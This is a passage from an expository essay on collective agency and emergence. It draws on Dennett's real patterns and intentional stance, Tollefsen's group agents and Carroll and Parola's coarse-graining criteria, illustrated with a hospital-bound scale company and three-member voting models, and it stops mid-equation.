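# Nonlocal emergence and collective agency: when a group's goals are real patterns

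## Real patterns, the intentional stance and groups that seem to act

Philosophers and social scientists use "collective agency" to mean a group acting on goals, as when people say that a company wants a market or a government fears a war. Often such talk is shorthand for what the members want. But sometimes no member wants what the group is said to want, and then it is unclear what the talk describes, if anything.

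Suppose a company makes kitchen scales. A sales manager who is short of her quarterly target takes an order from a hospital supplier. Nurses complain that the casing is hard to clean, so an engineer redesigns it. A buyer finds that the new plastic is cheaper on a three-year contract and signs one. The finance department, which looks only at margins, closes the least profitable product line, which is a kitchen line. Four years later, the company sells mostly to hospitals. An analyst at a rival firm writes that it "wants the hospital market". She predicts from this that it will bid for the next large hospital tender, and that it will match a price cut in the hospital market but ignore one in the supermarkets. Suppose she is usually right, even though no manager ever set out to enter the hospital market. If asked about their decisions, the managers would talk about a target, a complaint, a contract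 or a margin.

Is the goal real, or only a handy way of talking? According to one answer, which draws on the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, that depends on how much the analyst can leave out and still predict what the company will do. If she knows nothing about the sales target or the plastic, yet her forecasts come true, she must be tracking some regularity in the company.

### Two descriptions of one company

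A micro description of the company gives the states of its individual members and how those states change. A macro description covers the same company in fewer variables, at the level of the group: its main market, its prices, perhaps its goal. The physicist Sean Carroll and his co-author Achyuth Parola give these notions a precise form. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, treat a theory as a set of possible states plus a rule that carries each state forward in time. For a system with I parts, a micro state is a list with one entry per part:

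a = (a₁, a₂, …, a_I)

A coarse-graining map, Φ, is a fixed rule that assigns a macro state b = Φ(a) to each micro state a. Usually many micro states share one macro state. For example, the company is "mainly in hospitals" whether the plastic contract runs for two years or three, and no matter who runs sales.

The company's state depends wholly on its members' states if fixing every entry in the list also fixes b. Two companies whose members are in the same states then cannot have different goals, though two companies with the same goal can differ in almost everything else. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. It rules out a group mind that exists as something extra beyond the members. But it is a weak condition, because it also holds for properties that are useless for prediction, such as the number of managers whose surnames begin with a vowel.

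The claim of dependence can stand, but "members' states" has to include contracts, stock and software as well as the contents of people's heads. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, argue that a collective's beliefs or intentions can fail to supervene on those of its members, and they draw attention to the role of non-human factors. The plastic contract binds the company even if the buyer has forgotten signing it.

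### When a pattern is real

Dependence is easy to come by, then, so we need another test for whether a group's goals are real patterns. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked when a pattern in data is real and when it is only apparent. His main example is a set of six images, each ten dots deep and ninety across. One program printed all six, repeating ten black dots and then ten white along every row to make five black bars, but with different amounts of random noise. In one image the bars are almost perfect. In others they are still visible among many wrong dots, and in the last the noise hides them completely.

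The crudest way to send someone an image is to list every dot in turn. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits and works equally well for any image. A fairly clean image can be sent in a much shorter message that states the rule for the bars and then names the few dots that break it. Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls data random if no description of them is shorter than the full list. If a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", the data contain a real pattern.

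A little arithmetic gives a feel for how much noise a pattern can bear. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so naming the exceptions one by one stops paying at around ninety of them. Better codes exist. If noise flips each dot independently with probability p, Claude Shannon's theory of information puts the shortest average message about the flips at 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

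With one dot in a hundred flipped, specifying which dots are flipped takes about 73 bits, plus a few dozen for the rule about bars. With a quarter flipped, it takes about 730 bits, so the whole message is still slightly shorter than the bit map. With half flipped, it takes the full 900, and adding the rule makes the message longer than the bit map. Dennett likewise concludes that the pattern did not survive in his last image, even though it was used to make the image.

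A scheme for naming images has to cover every possible image of 900 dots. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of those, so in the worst case a name is as long as the bit map. Calling the images A to F and sending a single letter therefore doesn't compress them. Similarly, applying the label "hospital strategy" to whatever the kitchen-scale company happened to do compresses nothing. The label compresses a description of the company's behavior only within a general way of describing companies in which those words rule out most of what the company might have done next.

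People who want a forecast rarely need an exact copy. Dennett imagines someone who bets on the next dot using only the bar rule and allows for a known share of errors when choosing odds. That person will do better than chance, perhaps much better. A more elaborate rule might catch some of the errors but would take more calculation, and whether it is worth using depends on how much a mistake matters.

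Dots on a page do not do anything, so Dennett turned to the Game of Life for an example of a pattern that behaves. The mathematician John Conway invented this grid world, in which each cell is either on or off. At every tick, one rule determines each cell's next state. If two of its eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it was; if three are on, it is on; otherwise, it is off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, and it is perfectly predictable.

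In Conway's Game of Life, five live cells in a certain arrangement make a *glider*, a shape that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks. Anyone who knows this can predict that an undisturbed glider will be 100 cells along after 400 ticks, without working out the state of a single cell. Computing the same result cell by cell, on a patch 110 cells square, takes nearly five million applications of the rule. Yet the cells only switch on and off in place, and their states determine everything about the glider. Describing the grid in terms of gliders adds nothing to the grid, but it allows predictions with far less computation. Because stray debris can destroy a glider, these predictions are only usually right, while the rule for cells has no exceptions.

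Critics had attacked Dennett's older comparison with centres of gravity from both sides. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful simplifications but strictly speaking false, while Fred Dretske thought they were plainly real. Dennett replied by asking what makes some abstract objects worth taking seriously. He defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. It is as exactly defined as any centre of gravity, but no science has a use for it. Centres of gravity are worth taking seriously because they help to represent real forces, even when there is nothing at that point. A ring's centre of gravity, for example, lies in its hole. Looking for a company's goal inside one of its managers may be a mistake like looking for metal in that hole.

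### The intentional stance

A thought experiment connects the Game of Life to goals. Gliders and similar objects can serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer, so a large enough configuration of cells could play chess against itself. An observer could predict its behavior by tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move.

The second method is what Dennett (1981) calls the intentional stance. *True Believers* contrasts it with two other strategies. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its material constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance goes further and treats the thing as a rational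 agent.

Someone using the intentional stance first decides to treat a thing as rational. They then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. As a rule of thumb, they credit it with the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Next they work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. The analyst reasons this way about the kitchen-scale company. The company sells to hospitals, so it ought to know about a tender that hospitals have advertised. It wants hospital sales, so the analyst predicts that it will bid. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward where the facts require it. False beliefs and self-defeating desires are possible, but each needs a special explanation.

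Predictions from the intentional stance are often coarse. In a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. The stance may not identify the move the player will make, but it rules out most of the others. It must also predict something we didn't already know. Dennett notes that one could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Similarly, attributing a goal to a company adds nothing if the goal merely restates last year's sales figures.

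One worry is that all this reflects only the limits of human predictors. Dennett considers a version of it from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles, without thinking of anyone as wanting or believing anything. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they have already foreseen the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and vibrations of his vocal cords. The question is what, if anything, they would be missing.

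Dennett answers that the broker could have placed the order in indefinitely many other ways. He could have used other words or another telephone, or a different broker could have called, and the market would have gone on just as it did. These physically different events belong together because they are all orders for 500 shares. The Martians could predict the actual event correctly, and even compute each alternative separately, without seeing that the alternatives form a class and that what happens next depends on membership in that class. They would then have missed a fact about the world, one that holds whether or not any human finds it convenient.

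He then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is on his way home with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human, who hears her side of the call, predicts that within the hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate every bend and near-collision on the way. The human's success without those calculations looks like magic to the Martian.

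Dennett calls his position a mild realism, and it sits between two better-known views. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are inner objects, formulas in a "language of thought" that the brain contains. The order visible in behaviour is then a blurred view of a cleaner order inside the head. On Dennett's other side is Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it, which makes beliefs and goals something close to useful fictions. (Paul Churchland goes further than Rorty and denies that there are beliefs at all; he expects neuroscience to find a much better way of predicting people.)

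Dennett answers Rorty by pointing to the intentional stance's track record. Astrology is also an intricate system of patterns, but people have made money only by selling it, never by betting on it. He answers Fodor with another set of images. He scattered black dots most thickly around five evenly spaced positions, then placed a narrow slit, three dots tall, on the image at random and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. After many repetitions, fairly sharp bars emerged, though nothing in the procedure specifies an edge. "Bars" describes the result well, even though no clean template lies behind it. Dennett admits that this doesn't refute Fodor, since there might still be sentences in the head, but it shows that an orderly pattern does not require an orderly original. The kitchen-scale company, with its local adjustments and no master plan, looks much more like this second set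 of images than the first.

So beliefs and goals, for Dennett, are real so long as talk about them predicts as well as it does, even if no single part of the system answers to the word "belief". (He accepts that two rival interpretations of one person might both predict well.)

### From organisms to organisations

The steps of the stance don't mention a brain, or even a single body. Dennett counts as a believer any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this method, and he tries the method on clams, thermostats and chess computers. Deborah Tollefsen, a philosopher at the University of Memphis, first extended it to groups in *Organizations as true believers* (Tollefsen, 2002). Her book *Groups as Agents* (Tollefsen, 2015) defends the view that certain groups are agents. The book starts from everyday speech, such as the remark that Google intends to develop an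 automated car.

Tollefsen (2025), in *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, restates the argument that beliefs and intentions are dispositions of a whole system rather than items inside it. These dispositions are tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. If people can consistently and usefully interpret a group's complex behaviour from the intentional stance, they have good reason to think the group has such dispositions and to count it as an agent. By "groups" she mainly means organisations with established ways of reaching decisions, such as firms, hospitals and universities, which keep their identity as members come and go.

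This differs from the simplest account of group attitudes, which the philosopher Anthony Quinton defended. For Quinton, saying that a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a case that is awkward for this account. Under pressure from their constituents, a group of politicians vote to ban an abortion procedure that none of them personally thinks the law should forbid. Because of the vote, observers would probably say that the group believes in the ban, so Quinton's account gives the wrong answer. On Tollefsen's approach, what the group believes depends on how it is disposed to act, for instance when someone proposes to weaken the ban. The members' private doubts matter only if they affect those dispositions.

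The encyclopedia argues against treating such talk about groups as merely a useful fiction. People predict and explain what groups do by ascribing attitudes to them, which would be odd if the ascriptions were simply false. But the encyclopedia acknowledges that false theories sometimes predict well too, so this success is evidence for the attitudes, but not proof.

Tollefsen also describes a court case about knowledge rather than goals. By her account, three tellers at the Bank of New England cashed separate checks for one customer. Each check was under $10,000, but the total was higher, and the law required banks to report cash transfers above that amount. The tellers' supervisor knew the rule but did not know about these transactions. Because no employee knew about both the rule and the transactions, all of them were acquitted. The court convicted the bank anyway. It treated the bank as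 knowing everything its employees knew between them and what followed from it, including the total, which nobody had added up.

A verdict is not meant to predict behavior, so the court's willingness to ascribe knowledge to the bank is weak evidence that the bank was disposed to act on such knowledge. Tollefsen does not claim otherwise. She argues that the ascription helped to produce the disposition it ascribed, since most banks now run software that tracks deposits and flags the ones that would break the rule. She borrows from the philosopher Victoria McGeer the idea that people ascribe beliefs and intentions partly to regulate one another, by setting up expectations that others try to meet. An institution that is treated as an agent for long enough becomes easier to predict as one. Her 2025 argument does not depend on whether institutions really have minds, since the expectations might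 be shaping only the individual people inside them.

The kitchen-scale company's staff never learned from a court or a mission statement that they were in the hospital business. If the analyst's forecasts keep coming true, the reason is how the staff's separate decisions fit together. She can test how far this explanation holds by leaving the managers out of her forecasts and checking whether she is still right.

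## The prediction test: dropping detail without losing the future

The analyst's check on herself, leaving the managers out and seeing whether she is still right, has an exact form. Carroll and Parola write the micro theory's rule for moving from one state to the next as E_α, and the macro theory's as E_β:

a(t + Δt) = E_α[a(t)]

b(t + Δt) = E_β[b(t)]

There are now two routes from today's micro state to tomorrow's macro state. The long route starts with what every member is doing, works out what every member will do next, and only then applies the coarse-graining map Φ. The short route applies Φ at once and runs the macro rule on the result. The macro theory emerges from the micro theory if both routes end in the same place:

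Φ(E_α[a]) = E_β[Φ(a)]

Mathematicians say that Φ "commutes" with the passage of time. For the kitchen-scale company, the long route would be to use every target, contract and complaint to predict everything the staff will sign next quarter, and then read off the company's main market. The analyst takes the short route and predicts next quarter's main market only from the fact that the company now sells mainly to hospitals.

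Both rules depend only on the present state. This is less restrictive than it seems, because the present state includes a person's memories and a firm's unexpired contracts. Carroll and Parola also write the rules as deterministic to keep the notation simple. When chance plays a part, the two routes must give the same probabilities.

They call a macro theory that has to meet only this condition an example of Type-0 or "featureless" emergence, because the condition doesn't involve parts and wholes. Their example is a quantum particle, whose wave function takes infinitely many numbers to specify. If the particle is heavy and its wave function stays tightly bunched, one can keep only its average position and average momentum, which will approximately obey Newton's laws. The map drops a great deal of detail, since many wave functions share the same averages, but the averages aren't built from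 smaller pieces of wave function. A company does have parts, but the commuting condition doesn't specify where among them a macro variable is located.

Some philosophers require more than this for emergence. *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences* (2019) does not count coarse-graining alone as novelty in the world, since the coarser theory describes the same things with some facts left out. Carroll and Parola can accept that, because they aim to avoid words like "novel" and "surprising" and ask only whether the coarser theory predicts.

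### Fixed maps, rough matches and limited domains

Φ must not change with time. Carroll and Parola require this because a map that could be adjusted to fit events would make emergence trivial. For example, a forecaster could predict that a committee will be bold on odd days and cautious on even days, then have Φ assign "bold" to every micro state on odd days and "cautious" to every micro state on even days. The two routes would always agree, but they would do so for any system, including a bag of gravel. The analyst faces the same temptation. If the company starts selling to vets and she decides that a veterinary clinic is a kind of hospital, her forecast is correct only because she has changed Φ.

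The match between the two routes can be approximate, however. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, measure the shortfall by the largest gap between them:

δ = sup |Φ(E_α[a]) − E_β[Φ(a)]|, over all micro states a in a chosen set A

"Sup" means the worst case. If δ is zero, the macro theory is exact on A, and if δ is small, the theory is good enough for anyone who can accept errors of that size. δ can also shrink as the system grows. For example, the average over a hundred members may obey no exact law of its own, while the average over a million very nearly obeys one.

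The choice of A matters as much as the size of δ. Carroll and Parola call the set of micro states for which a macro theory works its domain of applicability. Newton's laws work for the averages of a wave function only while interference between different parts of the wave can be neglected. Temperature works only for large numbers of particles. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, puts its relative fluctuations at about 1/√N for N particles, which is ten percent for a hundred particles and one part in a hundred billion for 10²². The analyst's theory of the kitchen-scale company presumably works while the company is solvent and independent, and stops working if a competitor buys it and sells off the factory. Such limits are acceptable if she can say in advance roughly where they are. If she draws them only after a forecast has failed, she is doing much the same as the forecaster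 with the movable Φ.

Even within a limited domain, most ways of dropping detail ruin prediction. In *Solo*, a podcast episode about the paper, Carroll begins with someone tossing and catching a crumpled ball of paper. She knows nothing about the ball's atoms and needs little more than the position and velocity of its centre of mass. If she instead had the exact position of every atom but no velocities, she would have far more data but no idea where the ball was going. Barnett and Seth make the same point about a galaxy in *Dynamical independence* (2021). The current average position and total momentum of its stars are enough to predict the future values of both perfectly (an easy case, since the total momentum never changes), but an arbitrary summary of the stars almost certainly won't predict its own future in this way. Nobody knows how unusual our world is in allowing useful macro theories.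 Carroll says he would like a theorem about what share of all possible micro laws allow any, but has no idea what the answer is.

### Three members and one bit

A group of three members illustrates the condition. Each member holds 0 or 1, which might stand for opposing or supporting a merger. At each step, every member adopts the current majority's view with probability 0.9 and the opposite view with probability 0.1, independently of the others. We call this the majority rule.

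The group has eight micro states, from 000 to 111. Let Φ keep only the majority, so that 000, 100, 010 and 001 all become 0 and the other four become 1. The majority persists if at least two of the three members adopt it. All three do so with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority persists with probability 0.972.

This figure is the same for 110, 011 and 111, because the members respond only to the majority. The long and short routes therefore give identical probabilities, and the majority passes the test exactly. The forecasts are still uncertain, since the majority flips about once in thirty-six steps, but a complete record of who holds what would not improve them.

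Of the 127 ways to sort the eight states into two non-empty groups, only sorting by majority both passes the test under the majority rule and helps predict the next step. Another 107 fail. For example, "what member 1 holds" fails because the forecast also depends on the other two members. If member 1 holds 1, he will probably hold 1 again when the state is 111, but probably not when it is 100. The remaining nineteen pass only because neither the current group nor the full state helps predict the next group. One of these is "whether all three agree". The members will agree at the next step with probability 0.73 whether or not they agree now, and knowing what each member holds doesn't improve that forecast.

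The majority fails the prediction test if the members follow a leader instead. Under the *leader rule*, each member, including member 1, adopts member 1's current view with probability 0.9 and the opposite view with probability 0.1. The majority is 0 in both state 000 and state 100. From 000, the next majority will be 1 with probability 0.028. From 100, the probability is 0.972, because each member will probably copy member 1 even though he is outvoted. A macro rule that uses only the current majority has to give the same probability for both states, so it will be off by at least 0.472 in one of them.

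Someone who merely watched the group might never notice. In the long run member 1 agrees with the majority 91 percent of the time, so the majority persists with probability

0.91 × 0.972 + 0.09 × 0.028 ≈ 0.887

A forecaster who always bets on the current majority therefore wins 89 percent of her bets. She still fails the test, because a rival who knows what member 1 holds wins 97 percent. Similarly, the kitchen-scale analyst's run of correct forecasts doesn't rule out that someone in the company knows something that would improve them.

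Limiting the domain doesn't make the majority pass the prediction test either. The majority is a perfect predictor as long as member 1 agrees with it, but at every step there is a nine percent chance that the group will enter a state where he doesn't.

Under the leader rule, "what member 1 holds" passes the prediction test because it persists with probability 0.9 whatever the others hold. So a variable can meet the commuting condition and still be a fact about one person.

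### Lumping the states of a Markov chain

The three-member group is a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. Mathematicians studied when the states of such a chain can be merged long before anyone applied the idea to emergence. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's condition, strong lumpability, applies to states that have been sorted into groups. For any two groups, every state in the first must have the same total probability of jumping into the second. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, a 2026 text, restates their theorem that if the condition holds, the merged process is itself a Markov chain whatever the starting probabilities. If the condition fails, the merged process is not a Markov chain for at least some starting probabilities.

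Atay and colleagues borrow an example from Kemeny and Snell, the weather in the Land of Oz. It is never sunny two days in a row, and a sunny day is followed by rain or snow with equal probability. After rain, the chance of more rain is one in two, and sun and snow each have a one-in-four chance. After snow, the chance of more snow is one in two, and sun and rain each have a one-in-four chance. Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" meets the condition, because sun is equally likely after either. The condition fails if sun and rain are merged into "no snow", because snow follows a sunny day half the time but a rainy day only a quarter of the time. Someone who recorded only "no snow" would lack the information needed to tell which of those odds applies to the next day.

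Under the majority rule, the eight-state chain is lumpable into two states, one for each majority. This lumping fails under the leader rule because 000 and 100 have the same majority but different chances of switching to the other.

Lumping works best when members are interchangeable. Atay and colleagues show this with a model of opinion in which 100 people each hold one of two views. At each step, two people meet at random, and one either copies the other or, with some fixed probability, takes the opposite view. If every pair is equally likely to meet, the head-count of one opinion is a complete macro state. It has 101 possible values, whereas the full list of who thinks what has 2¹⁰⁰. If the 100 people instead live in two communities of fifty, with weaker ties between the communities than within them, the head-count is no longer a complete macro state. Fifty supporters might be one entire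 community or half of each, and opinion will drift differently in the two cases. Two head-counts, one per community, restore an exact macro theory with 51 × 51 = 2,601 states.

Atay and colleagues conclude that the more varied the members and their ties, the smaller the chance of a useful exact reduction. Such reductions are therefore unlikely for organisations. An engineer and a buyer at the kitchen-scale company are not interchangeable, and neither are the people they talk to, so "mainly in hospitals" would be exactly lumpable only by coincidence.

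When a coarse description fails the prediction test, an outsider can sometimes detect the failure because past states help predict the future even when the present state is known. Under the leader rule, a majority that has just changed hands persists with probability 0.84, while one that already held a step earlier persists with probability 0.89, because member 1 is more likely to be in the longer-lived majority. In some systems, a short memory solves this problem completely. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) studies chains whose merged process depends only on its last k states. Under the leader rule, remembering the previous majority helps little, since it is only weak evidence of member 1's view and improves the forecast by less than a hundredth of a bit.

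### How much detail would help?

If exact success is rare, we need to know how bad a failure is. Carroll and Parola explicitly leave this open, along with the question of when such patterns exist, and refer to other work.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, start from an old dispute in physics about whether quantities like entropy belong to the world or to the observer's ignorance. They point out that the second view seems to imply that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. In their account, the observer chooses which variables to watch. If the past of those variables helps predict their future better than their present values alone, the description is incomplete, and the observer adds variables until the past no longer helps. Among all the descriptions at which this process could stop, there is a single coarsest one, which is determined by the dynamics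 rather than by the observer.

In the leader-rule group, an observer who starts by recording only the majority will notice the faint memory effect, look for its source and eventually record member 1's view as well. Majority and member 1's view together make four macro states, and the current one is enough to predict the next without knowing the earlier ones. Physicists have done the same with magnets. A piece of iron's response to a magnetic field seems to depend on every field it has been exposed to, but once physicists include its current magnetisation in the description, they no longer need the history.

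Shalizi and Moore's method can also reduce too much detail to the right amount. It merges any two histories that give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. If someone recorded all three members under the majority rule and applied the method, the eight micro states would collapse into two, one for each possible majority, without anyone having to suggest the majority beforehand.

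If macro states didn't have to be informative, the best score would go to a useless theory that lumps every micro state into one and always correctly predicts that the system will stay in it. Shalizi and Moore avoid this by requiring the macro states to predict the chosen variables as well as the data allow. They also propose comparing levels by their *predictive efficiency*, the share of the information in a description that helps to predict the future. They calculate it for a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, where only the internal energy fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict its future at steps of a millisecond, so the efficiency is 0.87. Specifying the molecules takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, of which about half help to predict the next nanosecond. At steps of a millisecond, the efficiency of the molecular description would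 fall to practically zero.

The comparison suits physics better than firms, since nobody can say how many bits it takes to specify a sales department. Barnett and Seth's measure is easier to carry over, because it needs only forecasts. Suppose one forecaster knows the whole history of the macro state b, and a second knows that and also the whole history of the micro state a. Each is left with some uncertainty about the next macro state, b′, which we can measure in bits with Shannon's formula. The difference between them is

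T = H(b′ | past of b) − H(b′ | past of b, past of a)

Statisticians call T the transfer entropy from a to b. If T is zero, the macro variable is *dynamically independent*, meaning that once you know its own past, knowing the members' states doesn't help you predict its future. The members' states still completely determine the macro variable at every moment.

For the three-member group the sums are short. Under the majority rule, 0 and 1 are in the majority equally often in the long run, so someone who knows nothing faces one bit of uncertainty about the next majority. Someone who knows the current majority faces

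H(0.028) = −0.028 log₂ 0.028 − 0.972 log₂ 0.972 ≈ 0.18 bits

So the current majority gives about 0.82 bits of information on the next majority. The full micro state gives exactly the same amount, so T is zero. The table gives the corresponding figures for other variables. For simplicity, its last column assumes that neither forecaster knows the past. The past would matter most for member 1's view under the majority rule, because his earlier views are evidence of the current majority view. If both forecasters also knew his view one step earlier, the full micro state would add about 0.13 bits instead of 0.19.

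| Rule | Macro variable | Bits it supplies about its next value | Bits the full micro state would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Current majority | 0.82 | 0 |
| Majority | Whether all three agree | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | What member 1 holds | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Leader | Current majority | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Leader | What member 1 holds | 0.53 | 0 |

Both columns of figures matter. "Whether all three agree" has a zero in the last column but is worthless as a predictor. Barnett and Seth say that a dynamically independent variable need not predict itself well, or at all, and *Software in the natural world*, a 2024 paper that builds on their idea, notes that pure noise can qualify. The current majority under the leader rule, by contrast, predicts quite a lot, but member 1's view would add a good deal more.

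Barnett and Seth expect that in many complex systems no macro variable will be exactly independent. They suggest finding the variables that come closest at each level of detail and using the whole collection to describe the system. Even in linear models, they expect exactly independent variables at every level when each state depends only on the one before, but none, except by coincidence, when it depends on the last two or more.

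Their definition also allows for an environment whose history both forecasters know. Applying it to a company requires this, because if the government announces a hospital-building programme, anyone who reads the news can foresee more hospital sales. Neither the analyst nor a rival who heard the news from the sales manager should get credit for predicting them.

Nobody can write down the full micro state of a company, so nobody can compute T for one. We can approximate the comparison by giving a second forecaster everything the analyst has, plus the managers' diaries, targets and contracts, and having both predict the next twenty tenders. If the second forecaster does clearly better, "mainly in hospitals" leaves out something that matters. If she does no better, that is only weak evidence that nothing important is missing, because twenty tenders is a small sample and she may not have known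 what to look for in the diaries.

### Can the macro description win?

So far, a macro theory can at best match the micro theory. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, claimed that it can do better, an idea that became known as causal emergence. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of comparing macro and micro descriptions, recounts that they compare what they call the effective information of each. They calculate it by supposing that the system is put into each of its possible states equally often, and working out how many bits the chosen state supplies about the next one. They then do the same with the macro states.

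A macro description can give more information about its own next state than the micro description gives about its own. In this example, two members each hold 0 or 1. Unless both hold 1, their next state is 00, 01 or 10 with equal probability. Once both hold 1, they stay there forever. If we start the pair in each of its four states equally often, the starting state gives only 0.81 bits about the next one, because three of the four lead to the same random choice among 00, 01 and 10. If we track only whether both members hold 1, the answer never changes, so starting with each answer equally often gives a full bit about the next one.

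The main objection is that the extra 0.19 bits come from the choice of weights. The micro calculation gives "both hold 1" a quarter of the trials, while the macro calculation gives it half. If both give it a quarter, the macro figure drops to 0.81 bits and the advantage disappears. This will happen in every such case because the micro state fixes the macro state. As long as both calculations use the same weights, the macro state can't contain information about the future that the micro state lacks.

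In the majority-rule group, each majority covers exactly four of the eight micro states. Weighting the micro states equally therefore weights the two majorities equally too, so the macro description cannot have more effective information than the micro description. It has 0.82 bits, compared with 0.86 for the full micro state, which also helps predict individual votes. By Hoel's measure, the majority is therefore not causally emergent, even though it satisfies the commuting condition exactly.

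A defender can reply that equal weights at the macro level are the natural choice for someone who can control only the macro state. A board that can take a company into or out of the hospital market has no reason to count how many arrangements of staff would realise each option. That reply is fair, but it concerns what an intervention would bring about rather than what an onlooker can predict, and the two can differ. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* makes the more general point that several popular measures of emergence, including effective information, are different quantities and can rank the same system differently.

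A real pattern in Dennett's sense doesn't have to win this contest. It is enough that the shorter description gives up little accuracy.

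## Goals spread over many members: local and nonlocal emergence

A variable can pass the prediction test and still describe only one member, as it does under the leader rule, so we also have to know which members it describes. To find out, Carroll and Parola compare the parts of the macro theory with the parts of the micro theory.

### What counts as a part

They write the rule for a single part, number i, as the sum of two terms:

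aᵢ(t + Δt) = E_self[aᵢ(t)] + E_int[aᵢ(t), {aⱼ(t)}]

E_self is what the part would do on its own, and E_int is the influence of the parts {aⱼ} that interact with it directly. One can write the rule for any system this way, however one divides the system into parts, so Carroll and Parola add two requirements. It must make sense to switch the interactions off, and each part's state alone must then determine what it does next.

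Particles meet both requirements. Dividing a cloud of particles into "all the positions" and "all the momenta" would fail, because no one can work out where a particle is going from its position alone. The employees of the kitchen-scale company are also reasonable parts. An engineer who loses her phone and email for a day carries on with her drawings, and what she already knows and intends roughly determines what she will draw. Dividing the company into "everything anyone knows" and "everything anyone wants" would fail for the same reason as dividing positions from momenta.

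Once we have the parts, we can draw them as a network with stronger and weaker ties. Parts that affect each other noticeably count as near, and the rest as far. Nearness in the network roughly matches nearness in space for atoms in a crystal, but not for people who deal with one another over the internet, one of Carroll and Parola's examples. The engineer may be nearer to a plastics supplier abroad than to the finance department upstairs.

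### Local emergence

In *local emergence*, or Type-1, a macro theory meets the commuting condition and each macro part consists of its own localised group of micro parts, with no micro part belonging to more than one group.

The standard example from physics is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, each of which responds directly only to its neighbours. The physicist Leo Kadanoff divided such a grid into square blocks and replaced each block with the average of its spins. These "block spins" are the parts of a coarser theory that describes the magnet over long distances. Similarly, to predict the Earth's orbit, an astronomer needs the position and momentum of its centre of mass and those of the other bodies in the solar system. Each body's own particles determine these values for that body.

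The members of a macro part can change. Molecules drift from one small volume of a fluid to the next, and a glider in the Game of Life occupies different cells as it moves. A company that owns a bakery and a tyre factory would be a social example if the bakers' states determined the bakery's plans and the tyre workers' states determined the factory's. Workers could transfer between the two, and the theory would be just as local.

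Carroll and Parola also distinguish maps Φ that have a short formula, such as the average that defines a block spin, from maps that amount to a long list. Defining a glider, for example, takes little less than listing which cells are on. They suggest that emergence is often called surprising because of long-list maps. A map from the states of several hundred employees to "wants the hospital market" would surely be a long list.

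### Treaties and mental states

In *nonlocal emergence*, or Type-2, the macro theory meets the commuting condition but does not preserve which parts are near or far from each other in the micro network. A macro variable may depend on many scattered micro parts, or macro parts may affect each other despite being far apart at the micro level. Carroll and Parola expect these two features to occur together in practice.

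Their social example is a treaty, which may play an important role in a causal theory of international relations, though nobody can identify it with a particular collection of people or things. Whether a defence pact between two countries is in force depends on what officers, judges and diplomats in both countries are prepared to do, and on what they expect of one another, though most of them have never met. The pact isn't the signed copy, because both countries would still be bound if the copy burned, and it isn't the two foreign ministers, who may be out of office next year. Someone who knows only that the pact is in force can still predict that if one country is invaded, the other will mobilise.

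Their other main example is a mental state, which might correspond to a state of all of a person's neurons together but not to a state of any localised group of them. They offer this as an illustration, without arguing for it. A reader who thinks that particular beliefs are located in particular parts of the brain can still accept the category without the example.

Carroll and Parola expect few such cases close to fundamental physics. In a ferromagnet, a vast number of atoms point the same way because each responds to those around it, so the dynamics stay local even in the macro theory. In biology and society, by contrast, information crosses the system much faster than the system changes. For example, a phone call takes seconds while an army takes weeks to move, so a theory that describes changes over weeks can treat the two ends of a country as if they were side by side.

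But if "near" means "strongly interacting", then two generals who speak every day about the pact are near each other wherever they live, and the treaty starts to look local. We can keep the category of nonlocal emergence by using everyday dealings to define the network before we consider the macro variable. For example, if the three members who follow the majority sit around one table and do nothing but vote, the majority is a local variable of one small cluster. If they instead run sales offices in three cities, deal all day with their own staff and learn once a month how the other two voted, the majority is nonlocal.

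### When the whole seems to move its parts

To allow for nonlocal effects on individual members, Carroll and Parola add a third term to the rule for a single part:

aᵢ(t + Δt) = E_self[aᵢ(t)] + E_int[aᵢ(t), {aⱼ(t)}] + σᵢ[a(t)] × E_nl[aᵢ(t), {aₖ(t)}]

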